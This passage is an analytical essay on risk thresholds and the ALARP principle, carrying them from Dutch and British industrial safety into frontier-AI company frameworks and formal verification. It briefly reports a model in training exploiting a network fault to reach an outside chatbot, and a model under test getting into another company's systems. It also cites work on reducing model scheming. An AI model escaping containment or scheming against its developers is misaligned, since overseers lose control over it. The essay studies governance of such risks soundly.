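The best argument for a fixed limit is that it protects each person equally. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* lists as a basic consideration that other people's industry should not significantly raise the risk we face in daily life without our consent. A cost-based test can give less protection to people who have few neighbours. Suppose a family of three lives beside a plant, each with a risk of death from it of 5 in 100,000 a year. Removing that risk for 50 years would avert 0.0075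 expected deaths, worth £15,000. With a disproportion factor of 5, the firm could refuse any measure that cost more than £75,000. Because so few people are exposed, the family could be left with a risk 50 times the Dutch limit.

Even the 2004 Dutch rules did not fully apply this principle. They classed houses as vulnerable only where there were more than two per hectare, so an isolated farmhouse had less protection than a suburban street.

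Jongejan judges policy by its total costs and benefits, and shows that a limit on individual risk can be justified on those terms. If people's aversion to a personal risk grows much faster than the risk itself, preventing a few large exposures raises overall welfare. Experts in the Dutch debate disagreed about whether the limit prevents many such exposures. Some said ordinary industrial standards would keep individual risks very low anyway, while others expected those risks to rise sharply without a limit.

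Fixed limits are also cheap to apply and easy to predict. For common activities the Dutch decree gives a distance, so nobody has to calculate a risk. The ministry's draft would set a distance of 50 metres around the gas store of certain manure digesters, which a farmer can check with a map and a ruler. The British nuclear rule of thumb on disproportion, by contrast, can support two different designs for the same plant, and a small firm may be unable to afford consultants to argue such points.

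Dutch experience suggests that a fixed limit shifts the bargaining to who pays, although a limit should also leave less to negotiate. The government gave the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65m to relocate its chlorine production, and the move ended regular chlorine trains in 2006. Dordrecht received €6m to strengthen its emergency services. Plant owners do not pay for the land around their sites that nobody else may build on.

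The drawback of a uniform limit is that one number has to fit very different sites. Jongejan accepts this more readily for individual risk, where the aim is fairness, than for large accidents. He argues that the criterion for large accidents is meant to ensure that money is spent well, so it should differ between, for example, filling stations and refineries, depending on what it costs to reduce the risk at each.

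## Risk thresholds in AI rules and company frameworks

Dutch planners have to apply one numerical limit to very different sites, a difficulty that most laws and company policies on advanced AI avoid by not setting a number. They require developers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, or to minimise it "sufficiently", and usually leave the developer to decide what those words mean. The clearest duty to reduce risk further is in Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, but the scope of that duty is uncertain.

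### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies built on capability thresholds, which require a company to add safeguards once its model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that these policies dealt mostly with whether a model could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. They proposed risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that raised the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

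"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would take them past that level. Companies would rely mainly on these capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle the decision. If the estimates improved, risk thresholds could play a larger part.

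Koessler and colleagues' proposal was mainly about where to set risk thresholds. They described ALARP as one possible rule for the band between two thresholds and accepted that it may keep companies reducing risk. They also reported complaints that it is vague, makes companies too cautious and holds back innovation, but they did not recommend for or against it.

They argued that risk thresholds reward innovation in safety because companies can choose how to meet them. If the threshold is the only requirement, though, companies are rewarded for meeting it at lower cost. A company that invents a safeguard twice as effective can use it to release a more capable model at the same risk.

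Koessler and colleagues also worried that thresholds would tempt companies to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of, say, a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the combined estimate, but it does not correct for optimism that all the assessors share. If the attack has five steps and each assessor understates the chance of their step by a fifth, the combined estimate is only about a third of the true figure.

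Companies have since adopted the easier half of the proposal. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capability instead of risk, and companies still usually do so.

### European law

Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but its duties have not yet taken effect. Providers must manage risks so that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, and for many of these systems the provider assesses its own compliance.

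The same paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". On a narrow reading, a provider must fix the design before it resorts to warnings, but may stop once the remaining risk is acceptable. On a broader reading, it must keep reducing even an acceptable risk. It could not then use cost as a reason to stop, so the duty would be stricter than ALARP. Regulators would probably interpret the duty as allowing some proportionality.

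General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different articles. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and under the Act their measures should be proportionate to those risks. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which gives the details, a company that signs sets criteria in advance for accepting a risk, includes a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

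A safety margin allows for errors in the risk estimate by making the limit stricter, but the company may still stop reducing risk once it meets that limit. The four designs show that the wording matters a lot. For example, "acceptable" could mean an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Rule | Cheapest design that complies | Expected deaths over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk must be acceptable | A | 0.45 |
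| Risk must be acceptable with a twofold safety margin | B | 0.15 |
| Risk must be ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 5 | C | 0.05 |
| Risk must be as low as is technically feasible | D | 0.005 |

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code. It is also the safety framework that California requires under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Once the risk is within acceptable levels, "taking into account appropriate safety margins", the company may approve the model. Koessler and colleagues found the same procedure in other industries. It requires no further reduction once the risk is acceptable.

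OpenAI's framework covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1bn of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI also estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But it does not publish the probability it would accept, so a reader cannot tell whether a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would be acceptable. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes an upper and a lower mark for the yearly chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people.

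OpenAI sorts models into three capability tiers for each of these dangers. In biology, a model reaches the second tier when it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, and the third when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Safeguards depend on the tier, so the company gains from placing a model in a lower one, much as Boeing gained from classifying an MCAS failure as "major" instead of catastrophic. OpenAI partly guards against this by treating a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, and it says it has counted models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

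OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, but it still treats its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The April 2025 edition of the *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, the risks must also be sufficiently minimized during development. "Minimized" alone would be stricter than ALARP because it has no exception for cost, but "sufficiently" makes the requirement a threshold. OpenAI's leadership sets that threshold after hearing from an internal advisory group, with oversight from a board committee.

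OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, names the first model to reach Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then the company was already rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence about Astra and an incident in which a model under test got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

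### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the promise to stop

A risk limit works as a ceiling only if exceeding it has a consequence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compared three early company policies and found that all three set conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment because its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known example of a company framework with a risk threshold. In 2023 the company was testing for improvements that would take the risk past "an unacceptable threshold", and later editions committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy did not require Anthropic to reduce risk further once it was below the limit, but Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not stay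 within it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may barely reduce the danger to the public. But without a commitment to pause, a threshold only marks a level of risk that should concern the company, which may decide each time that its own case justifies going ahead. Such a threshold is neither a ceiling nor an allowance in the sense used for power stations, because the company may exceed it.

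Koessler and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They thought that a threshold for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, should usually limit how much a model increases the risk. That increase has to be measured from a baseline, and if the baseline includes the models that rivals are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Even a baseline limited to models already on the market lets risk build up. If every release may add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, 20 releases can add 1 in 500 while each complies with the threshold. American reactors have benchmarks for a plant's total risk, which eventually stop such growth, but no company framework has one for the whole industry.

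In 2025, Google DeepMind described reviewing a safety case before launching any model that reached one of its "Critical Capability Levels". The review was to include an analysis showing that the risks had been reduced to a manageable level. "Manageable", like "acceptable", describes a point at which the work of reducing risk may end.

### Safety cases without ALARP

A British nuclear operator's safety case must show that risk is both below the limits and ALARP. The versions proposed for AI usually leave out the ALARP requirement. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk. A developer could complete either kind of case without asking whether it could add another safeguard cheaply.

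In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each generation of models brings new and unexpected abilities, which make such cases hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

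In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases into its process with *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI will stop training or withhold the model, according to a summary of the document in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This restores the kind of consequence that Anthropic gave up, though OpenAI can change the process or the standard at any time.

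In some respects OpenAI does more than meet a fixed threshold. On 20 September a model in training exploited a fault in the company's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, but 2.5 hours passed before staff stopped the job. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Its published frameworks do not require it to improve on 35 seconds. However, the improvement followed an incident, whereas *Edwards* requires a dutyholder to consider such measures beforehand.

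Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise most AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues warn that late cases can become "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company has already decided.

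An ALARP duty would also be weaker if it started late. Leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data may be fairly cheap before training starts. Once the model exists, doing so may mean retraining it, perhaps for hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer can more easily call grossly disproportionate. Owners of old power stations can make the same argument against upgrades, but an AI company builds a new model every few months and could cheaply leave the material out of the next one.

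A fixed limit and a duty to keep reducing risk also lead to different responses to the same result. Scheming is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and note that the developer may simply accept the rest as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer would first have to look for the next measure and show that it would cost too much.

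### Would an ALARP duty suit AI?

Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP in risk assessments for frontier AI, partly because the worst outcomes are so severe that even a tiny chance of them would appear to rule out every model. ALARP lets a company deploy once the effort and expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is a permissive use of the principle. The section on what a formal specification leaves out discusses whether ALARP's arithmetic works for such severe losses.

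Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ALARP may be too rigorous, too lax, or both for new or immature technologies. It can be too rigorous because it requires further safeguards, wherever practicable, even after the risk is no longer unreasonable, the point at which the car industry's standards stop requiring them. It can be too lax because a new technology may have no practicable safeguard that would reduce its risk to a level other people accept.

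Suppose human drivers kill one person every 100 million miles, a new robotaxi would kill five over the same distance, and the only affordable fixes would reduce that to four. Once the company makes those fixes, it has done everything reasonably practicable, so the risk counts as ALARP even though it is four times the human rate. If years later the robotaxi kills only one person every billion miles, the company must still justify each extra sensor it leaves out.

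The top band of the British framework answers the part of this objection that says the ALARP duty is too lax, because the robotaxi at four times the human rate could fall into that band however hard its maker had tried to reduce the risk. AI frameworks have no comparable figure. If legislators copied the duty without the upper limit, they would have a rule that is weakest when few safeguards are available.

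Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. A driving system that halved road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed could fail this test. They give examples of harm that a crash rate misses, such as the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. They also observe that companies concerned mainly with compliance choose whichever interpretation of a standard is cheapest to meet. ALARP can be interpreted this way too, and a word like "acceptable" even more easily.

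In Britain, relevant good practice settles most cases without any calculation, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Inspectors would therefore have to argue each case from risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable to decide a release. Common practice may form fairly quickly, since the main companies already use similar layers of training, filtering and monitoring, but at first it would reflect what a few companies had chosen to do.

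The American debate is about a different kind of rule, which would impose duties on a company once its model could do certain things. OpenAI has called on Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" safety regulation of this kind and has offered to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime. The wording of the law would determine whether a company had to reduce the risk to a fixed level or as far as was reasonable.

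An ALARP duty would affect the timing of a release most. A company that lacks a better safeguard can usually wait until it has one, and Asquith counted time among the sacrifices an owner has to weigh. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $3bn and let it finish a better safeguard. With each averted death valued at $10m and a disproportion factor of 5, the company would have to wait if the safeguard averted at least 60 expected deaths, for example by cutting the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by six percentage points. Nobody can reliably estimate such a reduction today. Under present frameworks the company decides for itself how to resolve that uncertainty, but under the British burden of proof it would have to wait.

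## Writing the duty as a formal specification

An AI developer can argue to an inspector in words that its risks are ALARP, but a computer can check the claim only if somebody writes the duty as a formula. Three formulas are plausible: a bound on risk, a price on risk, and a comparison with the safer options available. In the example of the four designs, a cost-cutting firm chooses a plant under a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The bound leads the firm to design A. The other two formulas lead it to design C but require much harder proofs.

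### A bound on risk

Under a bound L alone, the firm builds design A, the cheapest that passes.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, is designed to use up its bound. The agent carries out a proposed action only if the action's risk score is below a threshold. The user sets a harm budget, such as 1%. The method tries thresholds on past actions whose outcomes are known, adds one imaginary harmful action to the count as a correction, and keeps the highest threshold that stays within the budget. With 999 past actions and a 1% budget, it raises the threshold until nine harmful actions get through.

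Suppose a slightly lower threshold would stop five of those nine harmful actions, but the agent would have to ask the user about 50 more actions. If each question costs 10p of the user's time and each harmful action does £20 of damage, the lower threshold costs £5 and prevents £100 of damage, but the method gives no reason to choose it.

*Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in control engineering, where the lowest-cost solution can lie "on the chance constraint" even when safer ones would cost little or nothing extra. The paper's controller first finds the actions with the lowest probability of a violation, then uses cost to choose among them. Among the four designs, this rule picks D however much it costs, so it is stricter than ALARP.

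Brüdigam and colleagues defend this priority for a car passing a cyclist, where the car should take the safest sensible path even if it is slower. They minimise the probability of a collision only for the next moment, because doing so over many steps would make the controller nearly as cautious as one that plans for the worst case. If the cyclist swerves and no manoeuvre meets the bound, their method still gives an answer, whereas a planner that has only a bound finds no solution.

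### A price on the remaining risk

A price keeps the bound and adds a charge for the risk that remains below it. Let c be the cost of a design, N its expected deaths, V the value of preventing a fatality and F the disproportion factor. The firm minimises

c + ∫₀ᴺ F × V dN, subject to r ≤ L

The factor F has to rise with the risk. For hazardous installations, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets minimums of about 1 near the broadly acceptable boundary and 10 at the unacceptable one, close to the nuclear rule of thumb. A simple curve with those endpoints is F = √(r ÷ 1 in a million) for a risk r. Below one in a million, F can stay at 1.

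The integral charges each slice of risk at its own factor, so the slices nearest the limit cost most. With V at £2m, an individual risk of one in a million at this plant amounts to 0.005 expected deaths, worth £10,000. If x is the individual risk in millionths, the charge for any x of 1 or more is

£10,000 × [1 + ⅔ × (x^1.5 − 1)]

| Design | Cost | Charge for remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
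| A | none | £5.70m | £5.70m |
| B | £0.5m | £1.10m | £1.60m |
| C | £1.3m | £0.21m | £1.51m |
| D | £2.2m | £0.01m | £2.21m |

The firm chooses C, whose risk is a tenth of the limit. But C's advantage over B is only £85,000, and some other published figures would change the result. HSE's 2008 value of £1.65m per death, from its now withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH being the British rules on major chemical hazards), would make B the cheapest. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) uses a value of about £2.5m in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), and this value favours C more clearly. UKOPA also recommends a flat factor of 10 to companies that have not set their own, and under that factor the firm would have to build D.

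A specification therefore has to fix the shape of the curve, and HSE has no algorithm for doing so. A straight line between the same two ends would make B the cheapest.

Martin Goose, an HSE specialist, tried to supply a formula. In *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step* (2006), he multiplies three numbers and adds 3:

- "How bad?" is the base-10 logarithm of the average number of deaths per accident.
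- "How risky?" is the logarithm of 100,000 times the expected deaths per year.
- "How variable?" is the logarithm of the ratio between deaths in the worst accident and in the average one.

Each of the three terms has a minimum value of 1. At one chlorine site, the average accident would kill 2.52 people, which gives a term of 1. Expected deaths are 0.00659 a year, which gives 2.8. The worst accident would kill 4,515 people, almost 1,800 times the average, which gives 3.3. The factor is 1 × 2.8 × 3.3 + 3, or about 12.

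If every accident at the example plant killed exactly one person, Goose's formula would give about 5.5 at design B and 5 at design C. The firm would have to take the step from B to C, which costs four times its benefit, but could refuse the step to D, which costs ten times its benefit.

Goose does not claim that the formula reflects an underlying scientific truth, and the formula's result depends on how much of the plant is assessed. The factor is about 12 for the whole chlorine site but between 4.8 and 6.4 for individual sections of its pipework. An operator could exploit this by assessing the pipework alone and refusing an improvement that costs eight times its benefit, although the whole-site factor would make it compulsory. A formal specification would have to fix how much of the plant each calculation covers.

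### A comparison with the safer options

HSE treats ALARP as a matter of ruling measures out, not of balancing costs against benefits, which suggests a test in place of a minimisation. A design d passes only if, for every safer option d′,

c(d′) − c(d) > F(d) × V × [N(d) − N(d′)]

where F(d) is the factor at the design's present risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, has the same inequality for a single measure. The table applies the test to the four designs, with the curve for F and the £2m value used above.

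| Move | Extra cost | Most the firm must spend | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | £0.5m | £5.69m | Yes |
| A to C | £1.3m | £7.59m | Yes |
| A to D | £2.2m | £8.44m | Yes |
| B to C | £0.8m | £1.10m | Yes |
| B to D | £1.7m | £1.59m | No |
| C to D | £0.9m | £0.28m | No |

A and B fail because each has at least one compulsory move. C and D pass, so the firm may choose either, and it will normally choose C because it is cheaper.

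The comparison is slightly stricter than the price because it applies the starting factor to the whole move. From B to C, the comparison uses 5.5 throughout, whereas the price uses a factor that falls from 5.5 to 3.2 as the risk falls and averages about 4.4. At £1.65m per death, B would be the choice under the price but would still fail the comparison.

The comparison also avoids a specification that a system can always satisfy a little better, a danger that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted their framework to exclude. Design C either passes or fails, and once it passes, the system has no reason to pursue still lower risk, so a duty to go below the limit need not bring back endless pressure to optimise. With the price, a rule that simply minimises the total has no such stopping point, but a rule that passes any design whose total is within a stated tolerance of the lowest does.

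That tolerance has to be small. If it were £100,000, design B would pass, with three times as many expected deaths as C.

### What a verifier has to prove

A verifier can certify a bound by examining only the design or policy itself. To certify the price and the comparison, it must also consider everything else the firm could have done, either by proving the claim for all alternatives at once or by checking it against a fixed list.

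For example, a robot can cross a busy floor, with a 20% chance of hitting somebody, or go around it, with a 1% chance. The verifier can prove that a 1% risk is achievable by checking the detour alone, but to prove that nothing safer exists, it has to check that every available action carries a risk of at least 1%.

Computer scientists can already produce such proofs for Markov decision processes, which are models with finitely many states in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each state a number as a claimed bound on the best achievable probability or cost. A checker does a one-step calculation at every state, and if all the numbers pass, the bound holds for all policies, however long they run.

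Lower bounds need an extra condition. Suppose the robot may also wait in place. A robot that waits forever never hits anybody, so the true minimum risk is zero. But the claim "at least 1%" still passes the one-step check, because waiting leads back to the same state, which is already assigned 1%. Chatterjee and colleagues add a second number to each state, a limit on how many steps away the harmful outcome can be. Waiting makes that limit infinite, and the checker then rejects any claimed minimum above zero.

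They proved the certificates sound in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and also generated a verified checker. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a related guarantee for an algorithm that searches for the best policy. The algorithm recalculates the value of each state in rounds until a round changes the values very little, and the resulting policy is provably within a chosen margin ε of the best one. If ε is £1,000 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the algorithm stops when no state's value changes by more than about £5 in a round.

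If the factor is flat, these tools can check the price directly by charging each action for the expected deaths it adds. If the factor rises, the charge for one action depends on the risk of the whole plan. A verifier could then replace the curve with a straight line that touches it at the chosen design, which never overstates the charge. For design C, this would prove only that no other design has a total more than about £170,000 lower, although in fact none has a lower total.

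Some problems have a continuous range of options, such as the possible paths of a car. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses a method related to branch and bound, which divides the range into regions, calculates limits on the best result in each, and can discard a region once its best possible result is worse than an option already found. The rules are ranked by priority, and each can have its own risk measure and threshold. If a rule imposes nothing further once its risk is below the threshold, the threshold is still an allowance, and the method can use it up to improve lower-priority goals such as speed.

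All these proofs cover every policy in a finite model of a plant or a warehouse. Their main limit is that nobody has such a model for a general-purpose assistant. A developer can combine training data, filters, monitoring and release date in countless ways, and the effect of each choice on risk is uncertain. A realistic comparison for frontier AI therefore uses a list of measures.

### Why two upper bounds cannot be subtracted

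The comparison depends on how much risk a measure removes. A verifier may give only an upper bound on each design's risk, and the difference between the bounds may be far from the difference between the risks.

Suppose the verifier certifies B at 3 in 100,000 and C at 1 in 100,000. If the figure for C is exact but the figure for B is ten times too high, B's true risk is 3 in a million. The firm would then spend £0.8m on C, which has more than three times the risk of B.

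The error can also hide a real improvement. Suppose C relies on control software that is hard to analyse, so the verifier can certify it only at 2.5 in 100,000. The step from B to C then appears to avert 0.025 deaths. At a factor of 5.5, the firm need spend only about £270,000 on the step, so it can refuse it. A firm that wanted to keep B could get this result by analysing B carefully and C carelessly.

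The firm should instead compare the highest risk its present design could have with the lowest risk the alternative could have. This overstates the alternative's benefit, which is the cautious way to err when a firm wants to refuse it. If no lower limit is available, the verifier can use zero, which assumes that the measure removes all the risk. Safety engineers already do this by hand. According to slides from UKOPA (2006), the simplest way to assess a measure is to assume that it eliminates the risk. Goose likewise suggests starting from a measure that is completely effective and reliable, because this is often enough to decide the question.

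Eliminating all of design C's remaining risk would be worth £100,000, or about £316,000 after multiplying by the factor of 3.2. A verifier would therefore need to prove only that C's risk is at most 1 in 100,000 and that no safer design costs less than £316,000 extra. D costs £900,000 extra, so C passes however safe D is. The same reasoning does not show that B passes, because B's remaining risk would justify spending up to £1.64m and C costs only £0.8m more.

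If a verifier runs out of time, it has proved nothing, so the design should fail. This rule matches the legal burden of proof, but it also gives a developer a reason to keep the list of alternatives short, since each one adds something to prove.

### Leaving options off the list

Suppose the firm prefers design A and lists only D as an alternative, estimating its cost at £10m instead of £2.2m. At A's factor of 9.5, the firm must spend up to £8.44m to move to D. The £10m estimate exceeds that limit, so the firm has a correct proof that A passes, even though a £0.5m measure would avert two-thirds of the expected deaths.

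Omitting a single option can change the result. If the list includes A, B and D at their true costs but leaves out C, B passes because D is just too expensive. The remaining figures are all correct, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

An AI system that drew up its own list of safer alternatives would have the same incentive as the firm to keep the list short if its training rewarded cheap designs that pass. This could happen without deliberate concealment, because training could favour systems that happen to think of fewer alternatives. Someone who gains nothing from a short list should therefore write it.

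In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE asks the operator what more it could do to reduce the risks and why it has not done it. HSE also commissioned databases of risk reduction measures and their costs, so that its assessors would not have to rely on the operator to suggest measures. It accepts that risks are ALARP when neither its inspectors nor the operator can identify a further reasonable measure. An AI regulator could follow this model by maintaining a similar list of safeguards, and the specification would require a developer to adopt each one or show that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

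Showing that a design fails is much easier than showing that it passes, because a challenger needs only one good alternative, with an upper limit on its cost and credible evidence of how much risk it removes. Before approving a design, regulators could therefore give outside engineers, or a separately trained AI system, a fixed time to find such an alternative. If nobody finds one, that is evidence that the risk is ALARP, and the evidence is stronger the harder they searched.

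Inflated costs need a separate check. HSE tells its inspectors to accept cost estimates only for a solution that is fit for purpose and has no needless additions. The £10m version of design D would probably fail that check if the inspector knew what the equipment normally costs.

### When the gain is larger than the price

A finite price on risk cannot restrain an optimiser that expects a large enough gain. Suppose the firm has a fifth option, E, which is to run the plant faster. E has a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 and earns £8m more than A over the plant's life.

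The charge for E's remaining risk is £6.67m, which leaves a net gain of £1.33m. Design C has a net cost of £1.51m, so the price rule selects E, which brings the risk back to the limit. The same happens whenever the extra earnings exceed about £5.2m.

The result is the same for a widely used service. A service that exposes a million people to a risk of 1 in 10,000 for one year is expected to cause 100 deaths. At £2m each and the same rising factor, the charge is about £1.3bn. If that version earned £2bn more than the safest one, the charge would not stop the company from choosing it. A factor that rose without limit as the risk approached the bound would keep the optimiser below the bound, but larger gains would still push the risk closer to it.

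The comparison gives the same answer if lost earnings count as part of the sacrifice. Moving from E to C would cost the firm £8m in earnings and £1.3m in equipment, or £9.3m in total. The move would avert 0.45 expected deaths. At the factor of 10, the firm must spend up to £9m to avert them, so it may refuse. It may also refuse to move to A, B or D. If lost earnings do not count, moving to C costs only £1.3m, well below the £9m limit, so E fails.

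British practice partly supports counting lost earnings. Asquith's "money, time or trouble" is broad enough to include them, and HSE's cost-benefit checklist counts the business lost while a plant is shut down solely to install a measure. HSE also subtracts a dutyholder's own gains from the cost of a measure, such as the savings from having less damaged equipment to replace. It would be odd to subtract the earnings a measure protects without also counting the earnings lost because of it.

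The profit a factory loses when it stops for a week to fit a valve is a cost of installing the safeguard, whereas the profit a company would lose by giving up a dangerous process comes from taking the risk. HSE says the law rules out accepting a less protected but significantly cheaper option, and a firm could hardly avoid that rule by describing the saving as extra revenue.

The case for counting lost benefits is strongest when they go to the public. An AI system that helps find medicines may save more lives than its remaining risk is expected to take, and a specification that ignored this could block the system for a small improvement in safety. The specification could count the expected lives saved at the same value V and leave out the company's profit. This would at least stop the duty from weakening just because an activity is profitable. But the developer would usually estimate the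 lives saved, and would have the same incentive to overstate them as a firm has when it estimates its own costs.

If a specification counts private profit, only the bound limits the risk from the most profitable systems. Whoever sets it should then assume that the developer will let the risk rise to the bound.

### A worked case from weld inspection

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to calculate ALARP for a machine-learning system. Three of its five authors list HSE as an affiliation. It considers whether an image classifier should replace people who examine X-ray images of welds for defects.

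Di Francesco and colleagues define a model's risk as its expected impact over all situations and outputs, counting desirable outcomes as negative. The best model is the one with the lowest risk. They compare three ways of inspecting a weld. In the manual version, an inspector, who is assumed never to make mistakes, examines every image. In the automated version, the firm repairs whatever the classifier flags. In the hybrid version, an inspector checks the image whenever the classifier reports cracking or a lack of penetration (weld metal that does not go all the way through the joint).

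They tested the classifier on 246 images and used Bayesian statistics to allow for the small sample. It classified 2 of the 64 cracked welds as sound. The next table gives the expected cost per image, including inspection, repairs and failures.

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
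| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the choice depends on what share of the welds are sound. If all the defects are cracks, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. With an equal mix of the three kinds of defect, the threshold is about 84.5%.

This is a price with a factor of 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* examines the apparent conflict between such analysis and the gross disproportion test, and the weld example shows how much the difference can matter. If 100 of 1,000 welds are cracked, manual inspection costs £450,000 in total and the hybrid about £384,000, so the hybrid has the lower "risk". But the hybrid leaves about four cracked welds unrepaired, while manual inspection, assumed to be perfect,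 leaves none.

Those missed cracks account for about £215,000 of the hybrid's expected cost. Without them, the hybrid would cost about £168,000. Manual inspection therefore costs about £282,000 more and averts £215,000 of failures, so the extra cost is only 1.3 times the benefit. Any disproportion factor above 1.3 would require the firm to keep its inspectors, and HSE's guidance says that even a ratio of 2 may not be significantly different from 1 given the uncertainty. If failure costs were multiplied by 5, the hybrid would need about 97% of the welds to be sound, up from 87%.

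Assuming a perfect inspector makes the comparison harder for the classifier than it would be in practice. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that real inspectors get tired and miss defects, and their method can include realistic error rates.

The list of options matters here too. The hybrid sends an inspector only the images in which the classifier has reported a serious defect, which prevents unnecessary repairs but doesn't catch the cracks that the classifier missed. The analysis compares three options and omits an obvious fourth, which is to have an inspector check the images that the classifier called sound with the least confidence. This might catch some of the missed cracks for a fraction of the cost of full manual inspection.

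Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate when a firm may stop testing. They compare the expected cost of choosing now with the expected cost of choosing after more test results. The difference is the value of information, which is positive only if the results might change the choice. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, even perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth no more than £5,107, so the firm can reject any testing that costs more. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing, because the hybrid would probably remain the best choice whatever the results.

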